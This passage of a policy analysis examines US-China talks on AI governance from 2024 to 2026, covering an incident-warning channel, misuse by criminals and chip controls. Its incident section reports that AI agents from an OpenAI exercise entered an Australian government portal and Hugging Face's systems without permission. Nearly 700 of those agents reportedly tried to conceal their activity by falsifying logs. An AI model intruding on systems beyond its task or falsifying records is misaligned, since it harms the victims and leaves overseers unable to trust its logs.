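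O'Hanlon is right about monitoring, but he sets the political condition too high. Washington and Moscow agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty without settling Vietnam or the division of Germany. His point is more persuasive when limited to crises. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government would expect the other to use AI against it, and might stop sharing warnings or restricting useful tools when mistakes were most dangerous.

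Qi Haotian's answer is to make cooperation narrow enough to survive mistrust. He sets three conditions.

- **It should address particular problems.** The two governments would work on dangerous uses such as AI-assisted intrusions into hospitals or financial systems, and would not need to agree on political values.
- **It should grow in small, separate steps.** They could begin by adopting similar safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in parallel, with limited technical exchanges and joint exercises among unofficial experts.
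- **It should be compatible with development.** Restrictions should cover clearly defined high-risk uses and leave lawful ones alone, so that they do not widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

The worked example shows why small steps could help: each step the other side completes is evidence of how it will behave, and could raise a cautious government's confidence enough for restricting access to make sense. But a government might keep small promises that require no sacrifice and still break a more demanding one. Qi's condition on development is also hard to combine with an effective limit on open release, because lawful users and terrorists download the same file, and it can't be withheld from only one group.

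Zheng doubts that two governments can manage the problem alone, and wants them to agree on red lines that other countries could then adopt. His model is the leaders' agreement of November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which he admits was largely symbolic. He also says that governments should avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes", a phrase that would cover much of Washington's chip policy. The possibility of a third supplier supports his case for including more countries. But the others must reassure, monitor or pay each added country, so a small group may still be the practical place to start.

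Chan himself said before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He added that Trump's confidence in an American lead gave the president more room to approve talks. If he is right, Washington's interest in cooperation could weaken as China catches up, just as misuse of Chinese models would become a greater concern.

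### States that use criminals

Some governments employ criminals, tolerate them or steal on their own account. This weakens the shared-interest argument, which assumes that criminals are outsiders who threaten both states. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and employees of the private company i-Soon, over hacking that it said was done both for the Chinese state and for the hackers' own profit. Beijing rejects such charges and accuses Washington of hacking China.

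A government in this position gains from having skilled criminals and may expect them to attack other countries. It resembles the less exposed state in the example and would probably want something in return for cracking down. Qi makes the related point that state and non-state activity overlap, since the same companies, tools and people can serve both.

The two governments could still begin by cooperating against harms that neither wants. No government has an obvious reason to want an amateur to have a contagious pathogen. Both would be hurt by an attack that stopped payments between banks, even if each spies on the other's banks. A promise to control criminals in general would be harder to believe, and the record of the two countries' 2015 accord on commercial hacking is relevant to whether such a promise would last.

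### Chip controls as a bargaining chip

Critics in Washington can reasonably fear that Beijing will discuss misuse to win relief from American controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving customers in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify the end users before getting access to the chips. Sales to five other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, need further licences because the chips might be diverted. American officials said export controls were not negotiable. Daniel Remler of CNAS, who wrote *Red Lines*, expected Chinese officials to raise them anyway, because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

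The two governments kept chips separate from AI cooperation in public. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and neither did China in its account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China did promise more cooperation on AI in that account, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports, although its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, Rediff reports. The dispute over chips did not prevent the talks, but it could still limit what they achieve.

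In the example, chip relief would be a side payment, and probably a bad one. American officials regard the chips as central to the rivalry, so Washington might lose more by granting relief than it gained from the restraint. Relief could also increase the danger it was meant to reduce if Chinese companies used the chips to train stronger models and released them openly. Helping with software repairs or better safeguards would require Washington to give up less and would reduce the risk to both countries. It is unknown whether Beijing would consider such help sufficient.

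Using the same controls for two purposes creates a more basic conflict. Washington uses chip tracking mainly to slow China, so Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that any joint scheme would help enforce controls against them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will join, and it might have reason to if tracking served only to keep chips from terrorists. Xiao objects to mixing the two purposes from the Chinese side, arguing that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult when Washington treats every advance as part of a contest that only one country can win.

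### What each side learns from the talks

Talks about dangerous AI can also reveal a rival's abilities and weaknesses, which some Americans consider a benefit. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue shows Washington how China is developing AI and where it is failing (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She asked whether the United States wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read her remarks would have reason to disclose less in future talks.

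Bucknall and colleagues write that joint work on AI safety could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden weakness in shared software. A joint study of how AI might attack power grids, for example, could require each side to describe its own grid.

These risks depend on what the two sides share. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices could be explained without revealing how the weapons worked, and both sides benefited from preventing an accidental explosion on either side. The AI equivalent might be a general method for detecting attempts to get around safeguards. A list of questions that had got around them would be much more sensitive, since an intelligence service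 could use it too.

Both governments will presumably try to learn what they can from each other in any talks. This makes cooperation unwise only if they learn more from it than they would by other means and the resulting harm outweighs the gain in safety. The risk seems small when one government warns the other about a particular criminal group.

### Openness and developing countries

Open release has diplomatic as well as commercial value for China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while it held its first dialogue on AI with the Trump administration. In the example, this value raises the reward for release. When one release is enough, a state stops restricting once release earns it more than 8, even if it is certain that the other will restrict.

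China would give up less under a narrow limit, because it could continue to release most models and withhold only those that cross an agreed danger threshold. But users want the most capable models, which are also the most likely to cross that threshold. China would therefore give up more as its developers approached the frontier.

Restrictions also affect countries that have no part in the bargain. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which objected to undue restrictions on such exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, and Western governments feared that it would weaken existing controls on the spread of weapons. China has since sponsored further resolutions on the subject. It has its own interest in the issue as a major target of export controls, but the complaint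 is fair when it comes from a country that wants AI for its hospitals and schools and had no say in where the limit was set.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar complaint by letting countries that gave up nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and by committing the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Many of those countries think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. An AI agreement could offer access to hosted versions of restricted models and help against cybercrime, which would fit Qi's call for support instead of exclusion. But hosted access would leave users dependent on an American or Chinese company that could cut them off, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026. A government that feared this would have little reason to help remove dangerous open-weight models from servers on its territory.

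## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had each announced in writing that they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither announcement mentions terrorists, criminals or anyone else outside government who might misuse a model. The aim of keeping capable models away from such people comes mainly from television interviews with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Xi Jinping has called for joint work against the misuse of AI, without specifying whose.

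### From Geneva to Busan

In November 2023, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation*. But they issued no joint statement and began no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

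Misuse came up at the Geneva talks, but not as a shared danger. The White House said afterwards that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). In its own account, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The Biden administration left office without a second round of talks.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerned the two states' own arsenals, not third parties. It was a small step, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks "modest", but both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

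Donald Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, was mainly about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) leads with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, semiconductor companies and market access. China's account named AI as a promising area for cooperation, in the same list as telecoms fraud and money laundering, but did not connect AI to those crimes.

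### The Beijing summit, May 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, AI's hacking ability had become an urgent concern in Washington. Just before the summit, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale.

Bessent then promised a protocol to keep the best models from "nonstate actors", the clearest statement so far that misuse by third parties was a reason for the talks. Semafor reports that he expected the two sides to work out "best practices for AI" and called them the "AI superpowers", while insisting that the United States was still ahead. He did not explain what the protocol would require. Best practices could range from advice to companies on checking their customers to a rule about which models they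 may release.

China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May but described its purpose differently. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments and that both countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not mention non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Only Washington had publicly made preventing such misuse a purpose of the talks, though both countries may well have been worried about it.

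In July, MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, advised the governments to limit their dialogue to exchanging technical practices on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse. They advised against negotiating over export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. Leaving out these subjects would make the talks easier to start, but it would also exclude open release and therefore much of the problem of safety arbitrage.

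### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials met again on 20 September, when Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats".

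The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and that they would then discuss which dangers mattered most. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes his examples as "uncontrollable agents", "non-state actors" and "cyber non-state actors". Qazinform reported that the list also included the spread of biological weapons to such actors. Misuse by third parties and loss of control were therefore proposed subjects for later talks, and the two sides had not yet agreed on anything about misuse.

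China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports. They had already held AI talks in Geneva, so the ministry was presumably counting from the start of the new series.

Trump and Xi held their talks at the White House the same day. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, carried in Hindustan Times' *Respect, fairness, reciprocity*, Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. This is the closest that Xi's published remarks from these summits come to addressing malicious actors, but "misuse" could cover a terrorist's use of a model or a government's use of AI for war or surveillance.

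### The two September texts

Washington and Beijing published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

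| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | "AI" throughout; no agreement on a term |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
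| Its scope | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | They agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Misuse by third parties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The dispute over the term is the most visible difference between the two governments, but probably the least important. Asked about it on 26 September, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected its wording, according to a Chinese state-media report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The reply was polite but did not confirm that Xi had agreed to use the term.

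The two texts are nearly identical in substance, which suggests that officials negotiated these lines together. They commit the governments to very little, because an exchange of views need not produce a common rule and neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The channel might cover a criminal's AI-assisted attack on a bank, or it might cover only cases in which an AI agent has escaped its developer's control.

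Both lists are more specific about illegal drugs than about AI. The White House reported that in August China, acting on information from American law enforcement, had arrested 21 of its citizens for making and distributing drug ingredients. The Chinese list includes joint cases and dozens of suspects. The two governments can evidently cooperate against private criminals and publish the results, but they had no comparable results to report on AI.

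According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although both are meant to prevent misunderstandings.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim for November was to start discussing how each country sees the risks.

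Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, named three directions for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which more countries are heard. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its examples of serious incidents were models that go out of control or escape. It also mentioned deepfakes and threats to public safety, but not the terrorists and hackers on Bessent's list. A classification of risks could include them if American negotiators pressed for it.

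### Bessent's November speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release matters for preventing misuse because nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. But this was Bessent's expectation, and exchanging testing methods would not oblige anyone to act on the results.

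Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The understanding Bessent reported on human involvement in major military operations drew the most attention of any result, but it does not concern malicious actors.

Even as a military commitment, it is uncertain. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. The American side has not explained how much human involvement would be enough, such as whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

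Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" after the meeting is even less clear. He may have meant the military understanding, the September agreements or something the leaders had only discussed. Without a text, nobody outside the two governments can tell what the guardrails are or whether they cover misuse by third parties.

The various commitments and aims therefore differ a good deal in how firm they are.

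| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written by both governments in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both wrote that they would set it up |
| Keeping capable models from non-state actors | Stated by Bessent in May; a subject for discussion in September |
| Preventing "misuse and abuse" of AI | Stated by Xi, in China's account |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent |
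| Human involvement in major military operations | Described by Bessent; not in any written statement |

### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. The date comes from this report alone. The report also says the September agreement was to meet in the fourth quarter, while both official texts specify November.

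The Shenzhen summit might itself have counted as the exchange, since Bessent said in September that officials would reconvene there in two months. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, the next dialogue was still set for that month, according to a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin. This suggests that at least some people in China were waiting for a separate meeting. Neither government is known to have published results from one. Officials could have postponed the meeting or held it unannounced.

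The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September, both governments wrote that Trump and Xi intended to attend each other's summits, which would bring Xi to Miami.

### Who speaks for each government

The American delegation in Geneva came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. Since September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks. Both are economic officials who also negotiate tariffs. United Daily News reports that preparations for the November exchange were taking place within the existing trade consultations.

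This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He meet regularly, have direct access to their presidents and can raise AI without creating a new forum. A treasury secretary also has good reason to care about criminals who attack banks, and his department enforces financial sanctions. But talks between finance and trade officials include no obvious advocate for addressing biological misuse. Bessent has named it as a subject, though health and biosecurity agencies have no visible part in the dialogue.

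Because the same negotiators handle trade and AI, trade disputes can also disrupt the AI talks. The New York session that produced the incident line also covered tariffs and a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 November. If the trade talks had broken down, those negotiators would have had to decide whether to keep discussing AI.

Bessent and He can agree to hold a meeting, but they lack the expertise to judge whether a particular model gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical specialists, partly because of how the Geneva meeting stalled. Asia Society argues that both countries need institutions that can evaluate models, define danger thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It expects building them to take at least one to two years and thinks cyber and biological misuse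 would be a natural starting point, because both sides already recognise those risks.

China's Foreign Ministry has kept its own role. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed that political and diplomatic channels should coordinate the relationship while trade, finance and law enforcement departments strengthened their contacts, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement carried by the Los Angeles Times. Diplomats bring wider goals to the AI talks. On 28 September, Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July, China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none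 of them a major Western democracy. Beijing therefore has reasons to present any deal with Washington as a step towards broader rules, while Bessent treats it as an arrangement between the two leading AI powers.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump has opposed regulating AI and resisted calls to slow its development, arguing that either would help China catch up with the United States. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

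His alternative is to enforce existing law. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the Department of Justice. Bessent adds that developers should be liable for what their systems do, and opposes their requests for legal immunity. He said of the laboratories, "They can slow down anytime they want to." Liability could encourage a company to take more care with its safeguards. Prosecution works less well against misuse, because it comes after the harm, the offender may live in a country that will not extradite them, and it is unlikely to deter a terrorist who expects to die.

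Trump also claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". He was half right, since Beijing wants AI to be governed but does not want a slowdown. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gave development and security equal weight and opposed the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. In Beijing's view, a general slowdown would preserve the American lead and delay the benefits of AI for poorer countries. Pakistan, a founding member of the new Chinese-led organisation, similarly warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

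The leaders of two American companies asked the Security Council for more than Washington or Beijing has offered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

Limiting who may use a model need not slow its development, but it is still regulation. If Trump meant literally that he wanted to leave AI as it was, his position in September ruled out the protocol that his Treasury Secretary had promised in May. His talk of joint guardrails two months later suggests that he is more flexible, or that he does not regard an understanding with Xi as regulation.

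### What unofficial talks contributed

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has held 14 rounds since 2019, including at times when the two governments were not discussing AI. Much of its early work concerned weapons. In 2020, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then led Brookings, published a joint article about reducing the dangers of military AI. In January 2026, Chan, Qi and Zheng applied the same approach to non-state actors in their essays.

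Scientists had already proposed limits on both kinds of misuse through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants include leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere, among them Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction and autonomously carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks. The September 2026 texts have no equivalent, although the scientists had the easier task because they did not have to enforce the limits or answer for the consequences.

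Specialists in an unofficial US-China dialogue on the digital economy were meeting in October 2025 when Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The specialists agreed that AI creates "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). Chinese and European specialists have their own unofficial dialogue, which lets Europeans discuss these risks with China while Washington and Beijing negotiate without them.

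Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, says Track 2 talks keep communication going and build an expert consensus that can later support official talks. CISS makes this point mainly about nuclear weapons, but the recent history of AI diplomacy fits it. AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their AI dialogue, and that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. The two countries' leaders agreed to a new dialogue in May.

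But the hacking ability of the models released that spring explains Washington's interest at least as well as the experts' appeals do, and Bessent did not need academics to make him worry about the banks. Track 2's influence is easier to see in the incident channel, which resembles the emergency channel its members proposed in January.

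## Warning each other about incidents and sharing threat information

The incident channel can prevent harm only if someone in one country notices an event, judges it serious and sends a warning, and someone in the other country receives it and acts on it. Washington and Beijing have explained almost none of this. In his November speech, Bessent said either government should be able to alert the other swiftly to a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

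*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what either can build. That makes it easier to agree on than a rule about releasing models, but a government could stay silent without breaking any obligation.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, sets out the fullest public design for such a channel. They proposed it after the Beijing summit in May and before the September agreement, drawing on research at the American think tank IAPS.

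| Step | What the two governments have made public | What Karson and Koh propose |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | Nothing | Better reporting within each country, built alongside the channel |
| Judging whether it is serious | No threshold | It endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Sending the warning | One government alerts the other; no office or staff named | State Department with CAISI; Chinese Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration |
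| Contents | Nothing | Technical facts, without attribution or intelligence |
| Receiving the warning | No office named | The same offices |
| Responding | Nothing | No binding duty |

### From detection to response

A government will often hear about an AI incident from a company, which may be the developer, a cloud provider or the victim. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic senator, proposed the reporting of serious failures and a crisis line to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*.

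Karson and Koh admit that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they think waiting for it to mature would take too long. They have a point, because a victim may report an incident even when the developer does not. Still, if a government learns of an incident late, its warning to the other will be delayed, even over a fast line.

The plan would put the State Department in charge on the American side, since it already runs a similar link with Moscow. CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI in China, could pass a warning to specialists without first sending it up the political chain. This would separate the channel from the trade talks, but these agencies would have less direct access to the two presidents than Bessent and He Lifeng do. That access matters in the gravest cases. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that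 news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

The United States and China could warn each other about AI agents that are out of control anywhere in the world, or about an act by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Neither example involves a criminal, but one government can also mistake a criminal's attack for an attack by the other.

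### A criminal attack on hospitals in a third country

Suppose criminals download a Chinese open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it on machines rented from an American cloud company. They use it to shut down hospital computers across the Philippines and demand a ransom. The Philippines is an American ally and disputes parts of the South China Sea with Beijing, so people there might readily suspect a Chinese attack.

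Within hours, Philippine investigators trace the traffic to the United States. The cloud company shuts the machines down and finds the Chinese model on them. The model's developer has seen nothing, because the criminals ran a private copy. By Bessent's description, each government reports incidents involving its own models, so the warning would have to come from Beijing, even though it knows the least about the incident. It would make more sense for the government that first has good evidence to send the warning, regardless of who built the model.

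Washington could tell Beijing when the hospitals failed, which model and servers the attackers used, what the cloud company had shut down, and how to recognise the attack. It could also ask whether Chinese hospitals were failing in the same way. Chinese officials could then check their own networks, ask the developer whether it recognised the altered model, and look for suspects in China.

Without such a message, officials in Manila or Washington might treat the Chinese model as evidence of a Chinese operation. Officials in Beijing who saw only the American servers might suspect Washington of staging the attack to discredit China. Chan proposed his emergency line partly for such cases, because attackers can make an attack appear to come from another country. Bessent's claim about the attack on French shop refrigerators may have been a similar mistake.

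A bare denial from Beijing would achieve little, because a guilty government would deny responsibility too. Suppose, with invented numbers, American officials think there is a 50% chance Beijing was behind the attack. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time, a denial lowers their estimate only to 49%. Now suppose Beijing supplies evidence investigators can check, such as payment records that lead to a known gang. If an innocent government could produce such evidence 60% of the time and a guilty one could fake it 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 14%.

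Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel, presumably to prevent it from becoming a place to trade accusations. But the recipient will most want to know whether the other government was responsible, which Chan's line is meant to help establish. The two ideas are compatible if the sender provides facts that the recipient can check and lets the recipient decide who was responsible.

Even a perfect exchange would not restore the hospitals' computers, and the criminals could run the same model on servers elsewhere. Lawfare therefore presented an AI hotline as a second layer of defence, to be used when prevention fails. The Philippines, as the victim, would decide for itself whom to blame, but it would not be on a hotline between Washington and Beijing, so one of the two governments would have to pass the information on. And if Chinese officials had in fact hired the criminals,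 they would learn from the warning how much American investigators knew.

### Which incidents should trigger a warning

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government learned of the intrusion on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

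OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even a developer's own records may therefore mislead whoever has to write a warning.

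OpenAI was running both exercises itself, so neither case was misuse by outsiders. But a channel for warnings about misuse would still have to handle such cases, because the victim cannot at first distinguish them from crime or spying. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have suspected the American government for at least a week after the attack.

The table applies four suggested thresholds to these two incidents, the South Korean bank breaches and the hospital example. Several of the answers are debatable.

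| Suggested threshold | Australian portal | Hugging Face | South Korean banks | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters systems in either country without permission (Triolo, in VOA) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, in VOA) | No | Doubtful | Possibly | Yes |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
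| An act that either government could mistake for an attack by the other (adapted from Tom's Hardware) | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

None of the four thresholds would have covered the Australian portal, which belonged to a third country and suffered no visible damage. If it had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese officials might have spent ten weeks studying traces of an American AI agent in a health system, and the two thresholds based on harm would still not have required a warning. The target therefore matters as well as the damage, and an AI agent's entry into the other government's networks ought to trigger a notice even if it does no damage.

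A US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 is a useful model for incidents whose cause is unclear. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or "any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It also covered unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Only extremely serious incidents qualified, but neither side had to know the cause before notifying the other. An AI version could cover any unexplained attack on hospitals, banks, power grids or government networks that seemed to involve an AI agent. Specialists could determine later whether it was a crime, an accident or an act of state.

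A much lower threshold would fill the channel with notices of every intrusion that tools like ARTEX make possible, making the few that mattered hard to pick out. The two governments also hack each other to spy and would not report it, so if Washington reported every accident, Beijing could assume that each unreported intrusion was deliberate. Both governments therefore have some reason to keep the threshold vague.

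### Whether anyone would answer

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, in which one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave each side time to translate and consider the other's messages. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Washington used it to tell Moscow that it was sending carrier aircraft to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an American intervention in the Arab-Israeli war.

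Leaders used the hotline in crises. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine notices, such as those of missile launches, so staff had practice using the link when there was no crisis. Karson and Koh suggest an AI equivalent with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

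In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber warnings as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent one about interference in the American election, after the interference had been going on for months. The link worked, but a warning could do little about an operation that, according to American intelligence agencies, the Russian government had ordered.

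Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Karson and Koh report that American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

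In all four cases the two governments were already in a dispute, and Beijing could show anger by staying silent. It would have less reason to ignore a warning about criminals who might attack its own hospitals next, though it might still do so during a crisis over Taiwan.

Karson and Koh want civilians to run the channel because military contacts are often the first that China suspends. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He worries that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. A military hotline suits a clash between armed forces, where officers would have the facts, but a civilian channel is better for a ransom attack on hospitals, since companies and regulators would hold most of the evidence.

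In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche draws on the Cold War contacts. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so officials could still misread a technical failure as an attack. Cold War negotiators had an easier task here, because a missile launch is a distinct event that both sides knew how to recognise.

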